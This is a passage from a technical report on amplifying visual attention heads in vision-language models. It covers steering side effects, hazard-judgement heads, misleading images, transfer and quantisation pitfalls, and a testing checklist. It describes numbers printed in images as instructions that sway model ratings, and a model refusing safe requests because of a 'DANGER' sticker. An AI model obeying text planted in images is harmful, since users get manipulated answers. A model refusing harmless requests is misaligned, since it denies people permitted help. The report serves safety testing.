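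Ong and colleagues' formula made better forecasts. They learned $W$ and the probes from fewer than 2,100 unsteered answers per model. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the formula got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less good at ranking the effects by size, so it can help testers decide what to check first but can't replace the tests.

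The forecast assumes one fixed vector in one layer, so it would not apply directly to VHR. The measurement would be easier to repeat, by replacing the five steering strengths with five gains between 1 and 2, using prompts with images, and scoring the same behaviours.

### Could amplification disturb safety judgements?

Steering for a harmless purpose can also weaken safety training. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that making a text model more truthful also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. They attribute this to attention heads that contribute to both truthfulness and refusal.

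Vision-language models also have to recognise hazards that depend on the image. The answer to "Can I cross now?", for example, depends on the colour of the traffic light. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (October 2026), Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues traced how Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B form such judgements. They made 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as the light, and 57 pairs of requests that share an image and differ in one word. In each pair, one combination of image and request is safe and the other is not.

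The models often labeled unsafe images safe even when they could identify the hazard. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model made this error, it correctly answered a plain question about the hazard, such as whether the light was red.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues copied activations between the two runs of a pair to trace how the evidence moves through the model. They found it in the image tokens of the edited region in early layers, then in the text after the image. At 54% to 70% of the model's depth, it reaches the final token, where the model gives its verdict.

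Much of the last step, in which information passes from the text to the final token, depends on a small set of heads. The researchers chose 20 heads in each model and blocked them from passing this information. On text pairs not used to choose the heads, this removed 33% to 59% of the difference between the scores for safe and unsafe inputs, while blocking 20 random heads from the same layers removed 2% to 9%. On image pairs, the chosen heads accounted for 13% to 65% of the difference and the random ones for 2% to 12%.

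Head amplification could affect these heads, depending on the selection rule. A rule based on attention to the image would probably not select them, because they read the verdict from text. VHR might select them, because that text already contains information from the image and VHR's late layers cover much of the same range of depth.

It is hard to say whether amplifying these attention heads would help or harm. When a model detected a hazard but missed its significance, the final token moved only 13% to 24% as far towards "unsafe" as it did in correctly judged pairs. If these heads carried the whole shift and the effect were linear, a gain of 2 would double this to 26% to 48%. That might correct some close decisions, but the gain would also strengthen anything in the heads' outputs that favours "safe".

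The nearest direct test changes attention instead of head outputs. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues increased the attention that the text after the image pays to image tokens. In one version, they boosted all image tokens. In another, they boosted only the 10% of tokens that would push the text most towards "unsafe", multiplying their attention weights by 32 before normalisation. The table adds up the results for the three models:

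| Change | Image pairs judged correctly (of 180) | Missed hazards recovered (of 59) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | – |
| Boost all image tokens | 77 | 12 |
| Boost random image tokens | 74 | 14 |
| Boost selected image tokens | 93 | 32 |
| Make the threshold for "unsafe" more cautious | 78 | 18 |

Boosting all image tokens worked about as well as boosting random ones, and no better than making the model more cautious in general. Choosing which tokens to boost made a clear difference, but it also caused 15 new false alarms among the 142 images the models had correctly judged safe. Applying the same boost only in later layers recovered one of 59 hazards.

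The selected boost also helped on MSSBench, another test of hazards that depend on the situation. Out of 1,800 results (600 pairs for each model), the number of correct ones rose from 370 to 614. This net gain hides some harm, because 321 results became correct and 77 became wrong. Huang recommends reporting the two separately:

$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{\text{wrong to right}}{\text{all initially wrong}}, \qquad \text{harm rate} = \frac{\text{right to wrong}}{\text{all initially right}}.$$

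Here the repair rate is 22% (321/1,430) and the harm rate is 21% (77/370). The boost corrected many more results than it broke only because the models started with so many errors. At these rates, a model that was right on most pairs would have lost more correct results than it gained.

This intervention was designed to improve safety judgements, but it made a fifth of the correct ones wrong. VHR was designed to reduce object hallucination, and no published study appears to have tested it on hazards. VHR could also change how a model responds to instructions to be cautious. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, found that an image still influences a model when such an instruction makes it decline to answer. Amplifying visual heads might make the model more likely to answer, but they did not test this.

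### When the image is misleading

Relying more on the image helps only if the image is trustworthy. Suppose the image and the language prior disagree, the model follows the image with probability $p$, and the image is right in a share $q$ of these cases. If the model can't tell reliable images from unreliable ones, its accuracy is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

If the image is right 95% of the time, raising $p$, the probability that the model answers from the image, from 75% to 80% raises accuracy from 72.5% to 77%. If someone has altered most of the images and only 20% are right, the same change lowers accuracy from 35% to 32%. Every answer that amplification corrects in a test on unusual images would be a new error if the image were forged. This matters for systems such as those that check photographs submitted with insurance claims, because some users have a reason to alter them.

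The best experimental evidence for this risk again comes from text models. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models with up to 8 billion parameters to follow a supplied passage when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The steered models used updated information more often. They stayed fluent, kept their scores on general benchmarks and still answered well from memory when there was no passage. But irrelevant or misleading passages also influenced them more, a problem that tests with only accurate passages would have missed.

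Even a number printed on an image can be a misleading source. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) asked six vision-language models to rate the visual appeal of 700 street photographs from 0 to 10. Each photograph had six labels in turn, such as "Rate this image as 8/10", each with a different number.

The share of variation in ratings explained by the printed number ranged from 18% for Gemma-4-E4B to 77% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B returned the printed number whenever that number was 2, 4, 6 or 8. In the models that Shalankin tested both with and without reasoning, the effect persisted when they reasoned first.

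The label is worded as an instruction, so the models may have been following it rather than misjudging the picture. Three models were also tested with other wordings, including "Another person rated this" followed by the number. All the wordings had an effect overall, but a bare score such as "8/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B.

Amplifying attention heads could pull a model's ratings further towards a number printed in the image if it also strengthened heads that read text. Shalankin did not amplify any heads, so did not test this. Gemma-4-E4B would be a better model for such a test than Qwen3-VL-8B, which already copies most of the printed numbers and so has little room to get worse.

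Misleading details in an image can also make a model too cautious. In one example from *SAVeS* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B correctly helped with a safe task but refused the same request when the image contained decoy circles or a "DANGER" sticker. If amplification strengthened the sticker's influence, the model would refuse more harmless requests, and it could look safer to someone who measured only its refusal rate.

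### Settings that stop working

Even careful tuning may not keep side effects within a chosen limit. Raj (2026) tested this in *How Far Can You Steer?* by adding vectors to four text models. For each of seven behaviours, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best, and then the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on three general benchmarks by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tested these settings on new questions.

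The changes in behaviour carried over well to new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets of questions. The limits on lost accuracy held less reliably. With a limit of 1 point, only 37.5% of the settings passed both the behaviour test and the accuracy test on new questions. The share was 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with a limit of 5.

A model can fail the test even if its true loss is within the limit, because Raj required the lower end of the confidence interval to be within the limit too. Suppose steering changes 3% of the answers on a benchmark of 1,172 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. Accuracy is unchanged, but a 95% interval extends about 1 point below zero, so the setting could easily fail a 1-point limit by chance. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the benchmarks having too few questions. Raj also found that settings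 within the limit could damage abilities that the three benchmarks did not cover.

**New versions of a model** may respond differently to the same method. Fazli and colleagues tested other training-free methods and found that their effects on MMStar changed direction between models and between types of question. The choice of layers may also need to change. In Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' tests, hazard judgements reached the final token at 69% to 72% of depth in three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, but at 47% to 54% in two sizes of Gemma-3. A layer setting expressed as a share of depth might therefore transfer within a model family but not between families. Developers would probably need to search for individual heads again even within a family, because the models have different numbers of layers and heads.

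**Quantisation**, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, could also change the effect of a gain. There is a mathematical reason to expect this, but this report has no direct evidence from amplified models. Many schemes round a group of weights to multiples of a step size set by the largest weight in the group. Suppose a group contains weights from two heads, its largest weight is 0.4, and the scheme allows seven steps on either side of zero. The step is about 0.057, so a weight of 0.05 from the second head rounds to 0.057.

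If someone builds a gain of 2 into the first head before quantising, and that head has the largest weight, the quantisation step doubles to about 0.114 and the second head's weight rounds to 0. Applying the gain while the model runs would avoid this problem. But rounding still changes head outputs slightly, which could change whether VHR selects heads close to its threshold.

**The serving system**, the software that runs the model for users, could also cause errors. Many systems save time by storing the keys and values of a shared opening text and reusing them for later requests. If the system computed them without the gain, the model would generate an amplified answer using keys and values that weren't amplified. An update could also replace the code that applies the gain, and the model would then run without it and show no error message. These risks are inferred from how the software works.

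### Checks for an amplified model

The first check is to compare the chosen heads with random heads from the same layers. Raj's learned directions clearly outperformed random directions of the same size, which gives some confidence that the effects were specific to the behaviours.

Testers should then fix the settings and measure the result on new images. Some of these images should come from a different dataset, and some should be misleading, with altered objects or false text. Goyal and Daumé's results suggest testing three things separately:

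- unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic and fluent writing;
- closely related abilities, such as answering from general knowledge when there is no image;
- the same related abilities when the input is misleading or adversarial.

The team should state the largest acceptable drop in accuracy before testing and use enough questions to detect it. If amplification changes 3% of the answers, measuring the change in accuracy to within 1 point takes about 1,150 questions, and to within half a point about 4,600. Reporting the repair and harm rates also shows whether amplification made some right answers wrong while raising the average.

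All safety tests need to be repeated with the heads amplified, even those that seem unrelated to images. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for steered text models, covers nine aspects of safety because steering one routinely affects others. For a vision-language model, the tests should include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and ordinary requests that are dangerous only because of what the image shows.

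Finally, the team should record everything needed to reproduce the amplified model:

| Item | Details to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and numerical precision |
| Heads | Selection rule, data used for selection, layers and any fixed list of heads |
| Gain | Value, affected token positions and any condition that switches it on |
| Serving system | Software version and rules for reusing stored keys and values |
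| Generation | Prompt, image resolution, sampling method and length limit |
| Tests | Date, datasets, stated limits and results with the gain on and off |

A change to any of the first five items is a reason to repeat the tests. Between full tests, the team can run a small fixed set of images with the gain on and off and compare the word probabilities with saved ones. If the probabilities become identical with the gain on and off, the gain has stopped working.
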